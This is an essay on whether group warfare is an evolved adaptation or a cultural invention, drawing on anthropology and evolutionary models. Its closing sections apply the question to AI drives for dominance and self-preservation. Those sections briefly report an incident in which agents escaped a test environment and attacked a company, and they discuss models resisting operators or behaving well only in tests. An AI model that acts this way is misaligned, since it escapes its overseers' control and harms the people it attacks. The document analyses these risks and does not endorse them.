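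Here *δ* is the share of deaths due to war, and *λ* measures how much additional altruists improve a group's chance of surviving a conflict. *F* is the share of genetic variation that lies between groups instead of within them. It matters because helping one's group spreads the trait only if group members are more likely than outsiders to carry it. The size of the group is *n*, so 1/*n* is the altruist's own share of the benefit.

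Bowles estimated *δ* from 15 archaeological and eight ethnographic sources on hunter-gatherers. On average, war caused 14 percent of deaths, but the figures ranged from zero at Gobero in Niger to 46 percent at a cemetery in Nubia. At another Nubian site nearby, the figure was 3 percent.

His most complete data, covering both war deaths and genetic differences, come from Arnhem Land in northern Australia. Among the Murngin, war accounted for about 21 percent of deaths, and 4 percent of the genetic variation in the region was between groups. With *n* = 26 and *λ* = 2, altruism could persist there even if it reduced a person's expected reproductive success by up to about 13 percent. Among the more peaceful Anbara, the limit is 2.9 percent. Even the lower figure is substantial, because without competition between groups, a 3 percent reduction would shrink altruists from 90 percent of a group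 to 10 percent in about 150 generations.

Bowles compares this with the extra risk of death that a warrior takes on. He assumes that everyone on the losing side dies, and that on the winning side a fifth of the warriors die while those who didn't fight survive. The extra risk is then 0.2*δ*, or 0.028 at the average rate of war deaths.

This loss rises in proportion to *δ*, and so does the maximum, so the frequency of war cancels out. Whether warriors spread depends on how different the groups are and how much extra warriors improve the odds of winning. In very large groups with *λ* = 2, warriors would spread if *F* were above about 0.024. The death rate matters more for kinds of altruism that also require sacrifices in peacetime, such as sharing food.

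That makes *λ* and *F* the weak points. Bowles says that *λ* can't be estimated for hunter-gatherers. If *λ* is 2, a group with ten percentage points fewer altruists than its opponent suffers 1.5 times the expected mortality, which is plausible but unmeasured. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles is a professor, biologists doubted his kind of explanation mainly because they thought human groups were too similar genetically. He answered with a median *F* of about 0.075 between peoples who speak different languages. He chose that comparison because he thought prehistoric wars probably happened mostly on the borders of expanding language groups, but the simulation represents wars within a population about the size of one language group.

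Langergraber and colleagues (2011), in *Genetic differentiation and the evolution of cooperation in chimpanzees and humans*, used a larger sample of human groups and found smaller genetic differences between them than earlier tests had assumed, no larger than those between chimpanzee groups. Chimpanzees also kill their neighbours at rates similar to ours, so the theory doesn't easily explain why they didn't evolve cooperation like ours. Bowles had suggested that the same process might operate in other warlike animals.

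Other critics, including Hannes Rusch, argue that the theory neglects defence and doesn't explain why men and women differ. A study in Northern Ireland measured donations to charities and schools before, during and after sectarian riots. People gave less to both their own side and the other. This result counts against the idea that conflict automatically makes people more loyal, but the study can't show how thousands of years of war would affect a population.

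War may not require altruism. Pandit, Pradhan and van Schaik (2017), in *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies*, assume that each man joins an attack only if he expects a net benefit. In their model, egalitarian groups tend to beat more despotic ones, sometimes even when the despotic group is stronger. The challenge for such a model is to explain why a man can't get the same benefit while hanging back.

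### How the Turkana punish cowards

The Turkana, nomadic herders in Kenya, have no central government that can draft soldiers, yet they mount raids with several hundred warriors, most of whom are neither relatives nor daily companions. *Punishment sustains large-scale cooperation in prestate warfare* (Mathew and Boyd, 2011) examined 88 recent raids to find out how they do this.

Researchers interviewed 118 men, according to the news report *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011). In 43 percent of raids, at least one man deserted before the raid began, and in 45 percent, someone behaved badly enough during it to deserve punishment. The community decided on punishment informally. The men often tied the offender to a tree and beat him, though the Turkana also impose fines.

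A warrior has about a 1 percent chance of dying in a large raid, which would add up to 26 percent over thirty raids. ASU News' *ASU anthropologist explores warfare as a form of cooperation* attributes half of all deaths among adult Turkana men to war with other peoples. The norms that govern raiding benefit an ethnic group of half a million, most of whom a given warrior will never meet. Mathew and Boyd therefore think that cooperation on this scale doesn't depend on kinship or familiarity. This goes beyond Tooby and Cosmides' sketch, in which a band's dominant family enforces the contract.

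Punishment creates a second free-rider problem, since each man would prefer that others beat the offender. Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, gave Turkana participants short stories about people who had failed to punish an offender. The participants wanted to punish these people too. They also disapproved of people who punished irresponsibly. If refusing to punish damages a man's reputation, punishing can be in his interest. However, the stories measured what people approve of, not what they do when a friend deserts.

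Critics of the 2011 study replied in the same journal that self-interest explains the behaviour well enough. A coward endangers the men beside him, so they have their own reasons to beat him, and a successful raider gains status and cattle. Participants in a large raid gain an average of 11 cattle each. According to *Intergroup conflict*, the Turkana also win over reluctant men by promising them a share of the spoils.

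The two explanations are compatible. The 11 cattle give a man a reason to join a raid but not to stand in front, and punishment can give him a reason to do that too. It is harder to tell how much punishment contributes, because there are no comparable Turkana raids without it. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, the data are also recollections by surviving men whom the researchers recruited in a town near an ethnic border. And because the Turkana are herders with rifles, they are an uncertain guide to how ancestral foragers behaved.

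### What warriors gain

In many small-scale societies, nobody forces men to raid. *When cooperation begets cooperation* describes war parties that men join voluntarily and often leave before the attack. Successful raiders gain status or valuables, while the whole group benefits from deterrence and access to territory. If the private rewards are large enough, self-interest could explain why men join, without any need for altruism.

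The best-known evidence comes from Chagnon's study of the Yanomamo, who live in the Amazon forest. Taken at face value, the figures he reported in 1988 show that men who had taken part in a killing had about three times as many children as other men (an average of 4.91 versus 1.59) and more wives (1.63 versus 0.63).

The comparison exaggerates the difference in number of children, because the killers were older. More than half of them were over 40, compared with about a fifth of the other men. Among men over 40, the gap was still large: killers had 6.99 children and the others 4.19. Ferguson objected that the killers also included headmen, who tend to have several wives for reasons other than having killed. The figures also covered only living men, so they left out any man who had died in a raid at 20 with few children or none. We therefore can't use them to estimate how many children a young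 man could expect to have if he became a warrior.

Beckerman and colleagues (2009) interviewed 121 elders and reconstructed the raiding histories of 95 warriors among the Waorani of Ecuador, who may have had the highest homicide rate of any known society. In contrast to the Yanomamo, the most aggressive Waorani men had lower reproductive success than milder ones. Beckerman and colleagues suggest that the timing of revenge may explain the difference. Yanomamo feuds had quiet periods in which a killer could use his reputation to gain wives, while Waorani killers had less time before the next attack.

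The third case is the Nyangatom, herders in Ethiopia. Luke Glowacki and Wrangham found that elders who had taken part in more warfare had more wives and children. This is probably because a man must give his bride's family livestock, called bridewealth, and a good warrior obtains more livestock over his life. But the study covered only men who survived to become elders, so it too leaves out those who died.

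The willingness to fight also varies widely within each society. Of the 137 Yanomamo killers, 60 percent had taken part in only one killing and one man had taken part in 16, according to *When cooperation begets cooperation*. Among the Waorani, two men took part in or provoked the vast majority of raids before their enemies killed them. A group may therefore go to war because a few members are unusually keen to fight, even if most would rather not.

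These studies suggest that fighting benefits the fighters in some societies but not in others. The difference seems to depend on marriage customs and the timing of revenge attacks, both of which are partly cultural.

### Dominance and prestige

Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished two kinds of rank, and warriors can gain either. Dominance is rank that a person takes by force or threats, while prestige is freely given by others who admire the person's skill or knowledge. A Yanomamo killer may have both, if his neighbours fear him and also want him as an ally.

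In egalitarian hunter-gatherer societies, influence depends largely on prestige, according to *Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science*. It also summarizes anthropologist Christopher Boehm's argument that such societies are equal because people band together against anyone who tries to dominate them, not because they lack competitive instincts. A war leader in such a society has to persuade men to follow him.

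Status competition can make up for some of the weaknesses of punishment. Admiring a brave man takes little effort or risk, and befriending him may be useful, so people have less reason to leave rewarding him to others than they have with punishment. Status competition also gives ambitious men a motive to start raids that the rest of the group doesn't need. Whether it leads to war depends on what people admire. A society that gives its highest prestige to healers or hunters directs that ambition toward healing or hunting instead.

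### Sex differences and overconfidence

The male warrior hypothesis, developed by the psychologist Mark van Vugt and colleagues, holds that conflict between groups shaped men's psychology more than women's. It starts from the same reproductive difference between the sexes that Tooby and Cosmides used. A man at risk of never finding a mate would have had especially little to lose by fighting. The hypothesis predicts that men will cooperate more when their group faces a rival and that both sexes will be particularly wary of men from other groups.

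Van Vugt, De Cremer and Janssen (2007) asked students to contribute money to a group fund. Men contributed more when they believed their group was competing with groups from other universities, while women's contributions hardly changed. In another experiment, participants learned to fear pictures of faces, and this fear lasted longest when the faces were of men of another race. This was true of both male and female participants.

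Boys who grow up with team sports and war films might react like this even without an evolved mechanism. The hypothesis was also originally based in part on the doubtful assumption that men stayed in the group of their birth, among male relatives worth defending, while women moved away to marry. In many foraging societies, couples live with either the husband's or the wife's family.

Johnson and colleagues (2006), in *Overconfidence in wargames*, studied decisions to attack more directly. They had 200 people play a computer game in which each led a country in dispute with another player's over a diamond deposit. Before playing, participants predicted their rank among the 200. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100. Most participants expected to do better than that, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked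 more.

Players with more testosterone were more confident across the whole sample, but testosterone did not predict confidence among men alone or women alone. The link could therefore reflect anything that differs between the sexes, including upbringing. The participants also played as individuals, so the experiment can't show why anyone would risk their life for a coalition.

Evolved psychology could also cause wars by leading each side to overrate its chance of winning. In the running example from Fearon's model, peace is impossible if each side does so by more than 0.1, even if neither enjoys fighting.

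### What depends on bodies, reproduction and small groups

The male warrior hypothesis depends entirely on biology, because it starts from the difference in how men and women reproduce. The studies of wives and children also depend on biology. But a group can give resources or influence to members who help it win without relying on biology. This requires only that members want something the group can give and that others can see who contributed.

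Beatings deter people through pain, while fines deter anyone who has something to lose. The Turkana show that punishment can work among hundreds of strangers, though it still requires people who can identify a deserter and who expect to deal with each other again. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* uses the Turkana to discuss how third parties can enforce commitments without a formal police force.

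In Choi and Bowles's model, fighters die, have children, and live in small groups with limited migration. Small groups matter because they stay different from one another, and anything else that kept groups different would have the same effect. In Bowles's formula, *F* is the share of variation that lies between groups, and *F*/(1 − *F*) is about 0.04 for Arnhem Land. If half of all variation lay between groups, it would be 1, and much greater sacrifices could spread. This is relevant to AI systems because developers can copy them exactly, and in a group of identical copies, no free-rider would have an inherited advantage over the rest.

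Culture can also keep groups different, because newcomers often adopt local customs. Bowles thinks his model applies even more strongly to learned behaviour. Customs such as food sharing and monogamy can also weaken the free-rider's advantage, because they reduce differences in reproductive success within a group (Bowles 2006, *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism*).

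Some evidence of this cultural process comes from Kenya, where *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* compared groups' norms in five areas of pastoral life. Differences in raiding norms best predicted how far cooperation extended, with an estimated effect about three times that of cultural markers. The other three areas had no significant effect. This fits the idea that competition between groups shapes the rules of war in particular, though groups that already cooperate may simply come to agree about whom to raid.

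Repeated competition favours whatever helps a group grow or replace its rivals, not necessarily hostility. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, fighting was favoured because conquest was the only way a group could expand. If groups could also have expanded by trading, tolerant groups might have done better.

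## The case that war is a cultural invention

In 1940 the anthropologist Margaret Mead argued that war is an invention, like writing or trial by jury. People are good at many things that natural selection never favoured. Most children can learn to read, for example, yet writing is only about 5,000 years old, so reading must rely on abilities that evolved for other purposes. Hunters already had weapons, language and the habit of working together. On this view, some of them used these to attack their neighbours, and the practice spread because others copied it or had to defend themselves.

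Many who hold this view think war began late, as people settled in one place. *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands* (Fry and Söderberg, 2013) gives nine reasons to expect little war among foragers who live in small bands and often move camp. Such bands have little to plunder and nobody with the authority to order others to fight. Their land is usually too large to defend, they have relatives in neighbouring bands, and people who quarrel can move away. Our ancestors were foragers for almost all of our species' history. If most of them lived like this and rarely fought, natural selection had little opportunity to shape a psychology for war.

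### Evidence from skeletons

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker listed 21 prehistoric cases in which war caused an average of 15 percent of deaths. Ferguson checked each case in *Pinker's List* (2013). Three entries duplicate others, three contain only one violent death each, which could have been a murder, and one contains none, leaving 14 cases.

These deletions don't lower the average, because the seven entries he removed average less than 10 percent. His more important objection is that the remaining cases are extreme. The highest figure, 60 percent, comes from Crow Creek in South Dakota, where attackers massacred hundreds of villagers in the 14th century. The victims were farmers whose bones show signs of malnutrition. On the southern Plains, by contrast, only one of 173 skeletons from before 500 AD shows signs of a violent death. Another four cases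 come from the Pacific coast, which had more violence than any other part of North America with a long record.

Ferguson also argues that war came and went. In the forests of eastern North America, signs of it increased after about 3000 BC, became uncommon for several centuries, and then returned as populations grew and chiefs gained power. This is evidence against a constant drive to fight, but weaker evidence against the theories of Tooby and Cosmides or Wrangham, who expect people to attack only when the odds are good.

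For earlier periods, Ferguson cites a study that found killings made up about 2 percent of deaths in Old World Paleolithic and early American populations (*War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, Scientific American). But the early record is sparse. *The controversial origins of war and peace* (Glowacki 2024) lists the African sites with human remains from the last 200,000 years, and most of those older than about 15,000 years contain only teeth or pieces of bone. Blombos Cave, for example, has nine teeth. Weapons also often miss bone. Among people killed in wars between American troops and Native Americans, only about one arrow in three damaged the skeleton. Glowacki points out that the same record contains almost no evidence of deaths in childbirth or animal attacks, though both must have happened.

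This reply weakens an argument against ancient war but doesn't provide evidence that ancient war happened. Researchers have found 61 skeletons with injuries from before about 14,000 years ago, and Glowacki suggests that fighting between groups may have caused the injuries in 20 to 30 of them. He calls this estimate extremely rough, and it assumes that none of the injuries were accidents. Even when an injury was clearly deliberate, the skeleton of a raid victim may look just like that of a murder victim. The anthropologist Paul Roscoe, quoted in *Violence Before Agriculture*, calls the data on war deaths "exceptionally fragile".

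The evidence improves towards the end of the last Ice Age. Jebel Sahaba, the Nubian cemetery with the highest death rate in Bowles's data, is more than 13,000 years old. Ferguson accepts it as evidence of war but doubts the number of victims, because many of the supposed weapon points were ordinary stone chips. A stricter count found four violent deaths among 41 fairly complete skeletons, but a 2021 re-examination found injuries on 41 of at least 61 people. The mix of healed and unhealed injuries suggests repeated raids. At Nataruk in Kenya, about 10,000 years ago, ten of 12 well-preserved skeletons had lethal injuries. Some foragers therefore fought before farming reached them, but nobody knows how much earlier such fighting began.

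### Killings among mobile foragers

Fry and Söderberg looked for evidence in descriptions of more recent foragers. To avoid choosing cases that suited their argument, they took all 21 mobile forager societies from a standard sample that anthropologists use to compare cultures. They recorded every killing described in the main early ethnographies, 148 in total.

| Type of event | Tiwi | Other 20 societies | Total |
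|---|---|---|---|
| Personal disputes | 24 | 50 | 74 |
| Feuds between families | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Executions within the group | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Executions of outsiders | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Disputes between groups | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Accidents and starvation | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 69 | 79 | 148 |

"Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War" (Fry and Söderberg, 2013) examines 148 lethal events in 21 societies. It classifies most as homicides, a few as feuds and a minority as war, but doesn't give a count for war. The closest category is disputes between groups, with 50 events. The Tiwi of Australia account for 38 of these, and without the Tiwi, disputes between groups make up 12 of the remaining 79 events. Where the numbers of killers and victims were clear, 55 percent of events had one killer and one victim. In ten of the 21 societies, no killing involved more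 than one attacker.

Glowacki mainly criticizes how Fry and Söderberg counted. If an ethnographer described raids but not particular deaths, the raids added nothing to the total, and the society looked peaceful. The Yukaghir of Siberia, for example, have one event in the data, a case of cannibalism during a famine. But the book that Fry and Söderberg used describes Yukaghir sentries watching for raiders, and attackers killing warriors in their sleep. Glowacki finds similar problems with the Kaska, the Micmac and the Andaman Islanders. For the Paiute, the source was a hundred-page study of sorcery. He also notes that Fry and Söderberg did not classify 13 killings as intergroup, though many researchers would. Including them raises the intergroup share from 34 to 43 percent.

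Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, objects that Fry and Söderberg measured the share of killings that result from conflict between groups, whereas his theory depends on the share of all deaths that do. Suppose that in one society 2 of every 100 deaths are killings, both in war, and in another 40 are killings, 15 of them in war. War accounts for all the killings in the first society and fewer than half in the second, but it causes 2% of deaths in the first and 15% in the second. The Tiwi seem exceptionally warlike in Fry and Söderberg's count, but of the eight societies in Bowles's ethnographic data, only two lost a smaller share of their members to war.

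Bowles also argues that motives are irrelevant to natural selection. If several members of one group kill a member of another, the effect on the two populations is the same whether the killers wanted land or revenge. This is a good reply about selection, but motives matter for psychology. If most attackers wanted to punish a particular man, they may have needed only an ordinary capacity for revenge and some loyal friends.

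Both critics also doubt that these societies resemble those of our ancestors. Many lived under states or beside more powerful farmers, either of which may have suppressed their wars. Some Mbuti in Central Africa got 60 percent of their calories through trade with farmers. Fry and Söderberg excluded settled foragers, who fought more, but many ancient foragers may have settled beside rivers and coasts where food was plentiful.

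Contact with outsiders can also increase violence. Fry and Söderberg object that Bowles counted killings of indigenous people by ranchers and settlers as war deaths. Bowles replies that this affects only two of his 23 estimates, and that removing those two lowers war's average share of deaths from 14 to 13 percent.

The claim that foragers generally had no war is hard to defend. Glowacki cites two older surveys in which at least 90 percent of forager societies had war. But occasional war may not have been enough to produce an adaptation. Ferguson argues that people could have evolved a psychology for war only if war was everywhere throughout our evolutionary history. That requirement is too strict. Glowacki compares war to predators, which an animal can evolve to avoid even if it seldom meets them. But the rarer war was, the more each occurrence must have affected survival and reproduction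 for an adaptation to evolve.

### In-group favouritism without hostility

People divide themselves into groups easily, which might suggest that they are also prepared to fight over them. In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues tested how little it takes to create a bias. They told schoolboys in Bristol that they had been put in one of two groups based on how they estimated numbers of dots or which of two painters they preferred, but the assignment was random. Each boy then divided money between two other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group. The boys still tended to favour members of their own group.

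Some choices went further than favouritism. A boy might have to divide points between someone in his own group and someone in the other, giving them either 19 and 25 or 7 and 1, respectively. The first option gives both recipients more, but the second puts his own group ahead. The boys leaned noticeably towards the second, giving up money for their own side to increase its lead.

A preference for being ahead can make peace harder. In the running example from Fearon's model, where A would win with probability 0.6, peace is possible if A gets between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. If both sides cared only about the gap between them, A would refuse anything below 0.6 and B would refuse to give A anything above it. The bargaining range would shrink to the single point 0.6, even though neither side enjoyed fighting.

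Daniel Balliet and colleagues (2014) combined many experiments in which people could give up something of their own to help others. On average, participants cooperated about a third of a standard deviation more with their own group than with another. The difference was larger (0.42) when participants' results depended on one another's choices, and smaller (0.19) when one person decided how much to give. This fits the idea that people favour their own group partly because they expect its members to help them in return.

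Some of the experiments also included strangers with no group label. Participants treated the other group about as well as these strangers, and treated their own group better. The bias therefore came mainly from favouring one's own group, not from wanting to harm the other. But these were experiments on cooperation, so we can't infer from them what people would do if they could gain by attacking.

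Favouritism towards one's own group, without hostility to outsiders, may even discourage war. A leader who cares about her own people has a reason to avoid getting them killed, whereas hostility to outsiders gives her a reason to value the enemy's losses. People can also be loyal enough to defend their own village without wanting to raid another. In survey experiments reported in *The Evolutionary Psychology of War*, people's willingness to fight and their feelings about those who refused depended heavily on whether their side was attacking or defending.

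### Looking for an adaptation in the mind

*Adapted to War*, the outline of a project at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), proposes to settle the dispute with psychology. If small-scale war shaped the human mind, people should have mental mechanisms that suit war too well to be by-products of something else. Bartusevičius and colleagues tested for such mechanisms in 25 exploratory studies, then in seven more whose hypotheses they registered in advance.

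The experiments used simple computer-generated figures. In one, two images flashed on a screen, and then a marker replaced one of them. People respond faster to a marker if they are already attending to that side. Participants responded 4 milliseconds faster when the marker replaced a group of men facing the same way than when it replaced men facing different ways. For women, the difference was 0.9 milliseconds, which could easily be chance. The result for men only just reached statistical significance, and the gap between the results for men and women, about 3 milliseconds, is very small.

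In another experiment, participants had 400 milliseconds to see how many figures there were. They were right 76.6 percent of the time for men facing the same way, 75.6 percent for men facing different ways and 75.1 percent for women facing the same way. Alignment alone can't explain the higher score for aligned men, because participants scored lowest on aligned women. But participants were right slightly more often with plain dots (77.6 percent) and counted them faster. Bartusevičius and colleagues nevertheless report that estimates for the aligned men had less error overall.

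When participants rated how dangerous a group looked, each additional member added about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. Making one member larger added less than 0.1, and this effect shrank as the group grew. The theory predicts these results, but anyone who knows that six people can usually beat four would give similar answers.

Bartusevičius and colleagues count 11 of the 14 hypotheses as supported, including one that was only partly supported. Two of the predictions that failed concerned how participants' own strength and the support they could expect from allies would affect how dangerous a group looked to them. These were among the most relevant tests, because the theories of Wrangham and of Tooby and Cosmides both require attackers to compare the two sides.

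Bartusevičius and colleagues conclude that people have mechanisms specialized for coalitional threats. They argue that neither a general interest in people nor learned associations can explain the whole pattern, and that the effects were small because the figures were so simple. All the participants lived in the United States, so the project is now repeating the main experiments in about 30 countries. Similar results everywhere would make it less likely that one culture's habits explain them, but wouldn't rule out learning, because groups of men are more dangerous than groups of women in most countries and people everywhere could notice this.

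### What peace requires

Glowacki thinks that people have to create peace between groups, and don't have it simply because nobody has invented war. Bonobos sometimes share food with members of other groups, but he argues that only humans have lasting relationships across unrelated groups in which both sides benefit and depend on each other.

In *The evolution of peace*, Glowacki (2022) uses game theory to examine whether cooperation or attack benefits the individual, his group or its neighbours. Their interests can conflict, as when a young herder wins cattle and a reputation in a raid that loses his group a valuable trading partner. Peace must therefore benefit both groups, and each group also needs a way to restrain members who would gain from breaking it. This is a version of Fearon's commitment problem, because a group that can't control its raiders can't credibly promise peace.

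After a series of attacks, the two sides also need a way to show that they have stopped. In the Andaman Islands, enemies held a ceremony in which the visitors expressed their anger through dance. Everyone then wept together, exchanged weapons and shared a camp for several days. Among the Ona of Tierra del Fuego, former enemies took turns shooting blunted arrows at each other. These ceremonies are learned customs, and people had to agree on what they meant.

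Glowacki argues that groups have cooperated for at least 300,000 years, the age of the earliest evidence he cites for trade in stone tools. But trade doesn't require peace. The Walbiri of Australia met their neighbours for trade and rituals between raids. Glowacki believes that the conditions for real peace emerged only in the past 100,000 years, and probably existed alongside intermittent violence. These conditions also made larger wars possible, because a leader with enough authority to stop young men from raiding can also send them all to war.

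These dates are uncertain because skeletons and stone tools can't show whether two groups had a truce. *Janus faced* puts the origin of peace much earlier and argues that war and peace evolved together over several million years. On either account, evidence that people once traded or made peace doesn't show that they had no adaptations for war.

### What text can pass on

The origin of war also affects what a language model could learn about it from human writing. This is an inference from the anthropology, and Ferguson, Fry and Glowacki do not draw it in these works.

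If war is mainly a set of learned norms, stories and institutions, children acquire it from other people, and much of what they learn is also written down, in epics that praise warriors, histories that keep old grievances alive and manuals that explain how to organize an attack. An AI system trained on this material could learn whom to treat as an enemy, which insults call for revenge and how to plan a raid. Its lack of an evolutionary history would be little protection, since on this view people didn't need an evolved disposition to make war either. This view is therefore less reassuring about AI than the view that war is evolved, even though it is more hopeful about human nature.

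A model could also learn from the treaties, pacifist arguments and descriptions of peace ceremonies in human writing. And learning about an institution isn't enough to put it into practice. A model can learn how the Turkana punish cowards, but a group of AI agents would still need some way to identify and punish deserters.

If war depends on evolved motives, a model trained on text has only descriptions of those motives to learn from. It could learn to predict what an angry man will do without wanting revenge, just as someone born without a sense of taste can learn which foods other people call sweet. Training might still give the model habits that work like the motives, but the evidence from skeletons and foragers can't show whether it does.

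Glowacki attributes war to a combination of culture, social structure and evolved psychology. If he is right, a model could learn the customs of war from text without acquiring any of the feelings that lead people to follow them.

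## The optimistic view: no natural selection, no will to dominate

If people fight in groups partly because selection favoured ancestors who did, a machine without ancestors might have no inclination to fight. The argument has three premises:

1. Drives for dominance and group aggression come from natural selection, not from intelligence.
2. Natural selection did not produce AI systems. People design and train them.
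3. Nothing else gives a system these drives unless somebody puts them in.

Writers often leave the third premise unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because a trait that selection produced in one case might arise some other way in another. Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) defends the premise by arguing that emotions such as aggression are sophisticated mechanisms, which don't appear by accident. The risk contract makes this plausible, since the abilities it requires of raiders are unlikely to arise together by chance.

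### Pinker on intelligence and wanting

Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. Intelligence does not supply the goal, so a very intelligent machine need not want power. People who fear a takeover, he wrote, project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence".

In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science excerpt from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker argues that intelligence doesn't imply a desire to dominate. He compares the fear that it does to expecting jets to seize cattle because they fly better than eagles. In humans, he writes, reasoning comes "bundled" with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is a competition. A designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, cartoon creatures that use their ingenuity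 to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

Pinker also suggested that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. The example shows that even within one species, intelligence can exist without a desire for conquest. But women are also products of evolution, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who repeats the example in an essay for Human Progress, adds that they still protect their own lives and resist anyone who tries to change their goals. A machine that did both could come into conflict with its owners without wanting to rule them.

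Pinker was still defending his position in 2026, in an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander. In a passage Alexander quotes in his reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker argues, much as he had in 2018, that people who predict disaster treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. Alexander responds that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that he doesn't need to assume anything more.

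That dispute is about ability, so resolving it wouldn't settle what a machine would want. But some of Pinker's reassurance depended on ability. In 2015 he expected slow progress to leave plenty of time for safeguards, and in 2018 he thought a power-hungry AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people helped it. The 2018 claim was easier to believe before companies connected AI systems to web browsers and let them run code.

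### LeCun's change of emphasis

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, applies the argument to survival as well as dominance. By its account, animals have a survival instinct because those without one left few descendants. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

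Zador and LeCun drew their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

However, these are contests between individuals, and Tooby and Cosmides argued that joint attack is more mentally demanding. Intelligence may therefore give a machine the ability to attack with others without giving it the desire to do so.

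In 2019 LeCun argued that machines would lack a dangerous drive because nothing had put it there. He later went further, writing in posts quoted by Futurism that evolution gave humans hardwired drives for dominance or submission, and that AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". Engineers would have to install that drive to submit, and it would protect people only if they succeeded.

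LeCun described the method in an August 2025 post, reported in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. Developers would build a system so that it could act only to achieve the goals people gave it, within guardrails such as subservience and empathy. They would also add many simple rules, such as not running people over. He compared these to the instincts of animals.

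*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* describes the cost module, the part of LeCun's design that would hold these drives. The system predicts future states of the world, the module scores them, and the system tries to keep the total cost low over the long run. Designers can build a drive into the module, for example by lowering the cost when people nearby show joy. They could also give resisting an operator a very high cost, so that the system would choose another plan. But it is hard to define resistance or empathy well enough for the module to recognize it in situations that nobody foresaw.

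LeCun's promise of submissive machines applies to a kind of AI he hopes to build, not to the language models most people use. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts systems that are safe by design with language models, which developers try to make safe by fine-tuning (further training). In a debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown, reported by The Decoder, he argued that language models pose no existential threat at present because they can't plan intelligently.

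LeCun has kept to his conclusion. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he expects AI systems to work like research assistants who may be better at science than the scientists directing them, and says that "we will still be their boss". Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks that keeping AI permanently subservient won't work and wants developers to give machines something like a mother's care for her child. LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal. They disagree about which drive to build in, but both want to do more than rely on AI lacking a harmful one.

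A drive to submit would also benefit the machine's owner more than it would promote peace. Zador and LeCun accepted that people would almost certainly use AI as a weapon, and that in the worst case armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war under human command. Leaders now have to persuade people to fight or punish those who refuse. A leader with obedient machines would need to do neither and would lose fewer of his own people. One of Blattman's five causes of war is leaders who suffer little of the harm, so obedient machines could make some wars more likely.

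### Boudry's domestic animals

Boudry allows for more evolution in AI than Pinker or LeCun do. In *The Selfish Machine*, published by Human Progress, he agrees that AI systems vary and that the market keeps the successful ones. He thinks this resembles the breeding of domestic animals, a comparison he also makes in a paper with Simon Friederich. Animals are domesticated if people control their reproduction, and they become feral if they escape that control. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to build and release, so GPT-4 did not, as he puts it, spawn GPT-5 after competing in the wild.

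Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but breeders can select for the traits they want. For thousands of years people killed dogs that attacked humans, or kept them from breeding, and most dogs are now friendly. Companies have a similar reason to remove bad behaviour from chatbots, since customers want safe and accurate products.

Animal breeding is a better comparison than the jet and the eagle, because breeding can change how an animal tends to behave. But the outcome depends on the breeder. Boudry himself mentions pit bulls and rottweilers, which breeders selected to be aggressive towards other animals but not towards their guardians. An army that selected AI systems in this way could get machines that reliably served its own side and attacked the other. They would be safe for their owners and dangerous to everyone else, so their behaviour would roughly resemble parochial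 altruism.

Domestication is also incomplete. Dogs still bite, and cattle still struggle when people try to slaughter them. Boudry wants developers to leave no trace of self-preservation in AI systems, so that they resemble the cow in a Douglas Adams novel that recommends its own best cuts to diners. Machines have no wild ancestors, which might make this easier. Yet Boudry also writes that nothing human is alien to language models, however hard developers try to remove it in post-training, because the models learned from what people say and do. Models could therefore retain some human tendencies from their training text, as dogs retain some tendencies from wolves.

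Three biologists and AI scholars who wrote about "Evolvable AI" in *PNAS* also warn that as systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by outward behaviour. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders always worked this way, knowing nothing about genes. He is right, but breeders had thousands of years, and a dangerous dog could hurt only the people near it. If a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, developers may release many copies before anyone notices.

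Boudry also argues that "goal" means something different for a computer than for an evolved creature. An evolved creature has drives that persist from one situation to the next and that it won't give up, together with a sense of self and a deep impulse to preserve it. A computer's goals, in his view, are narrow and depend on the task. A chess program tries to checkmate its opponent, but it won't resist being switched off one move before mate. He thinks developers should keep goals conditional, so that a system pursues a task only while it is running and always subject to new instructions.

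The distinction is clear for chess programs but less so for agents that work for long periods. One reader replied to Boudry that agents now pursue goals for about an hour and that this period is growing quickly. Another raised a 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Neither point shows that the agents had anything like an animal's drives, but an agent can carry out an attack with a goal that lasts only as long as the attack does.

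### What would change about war

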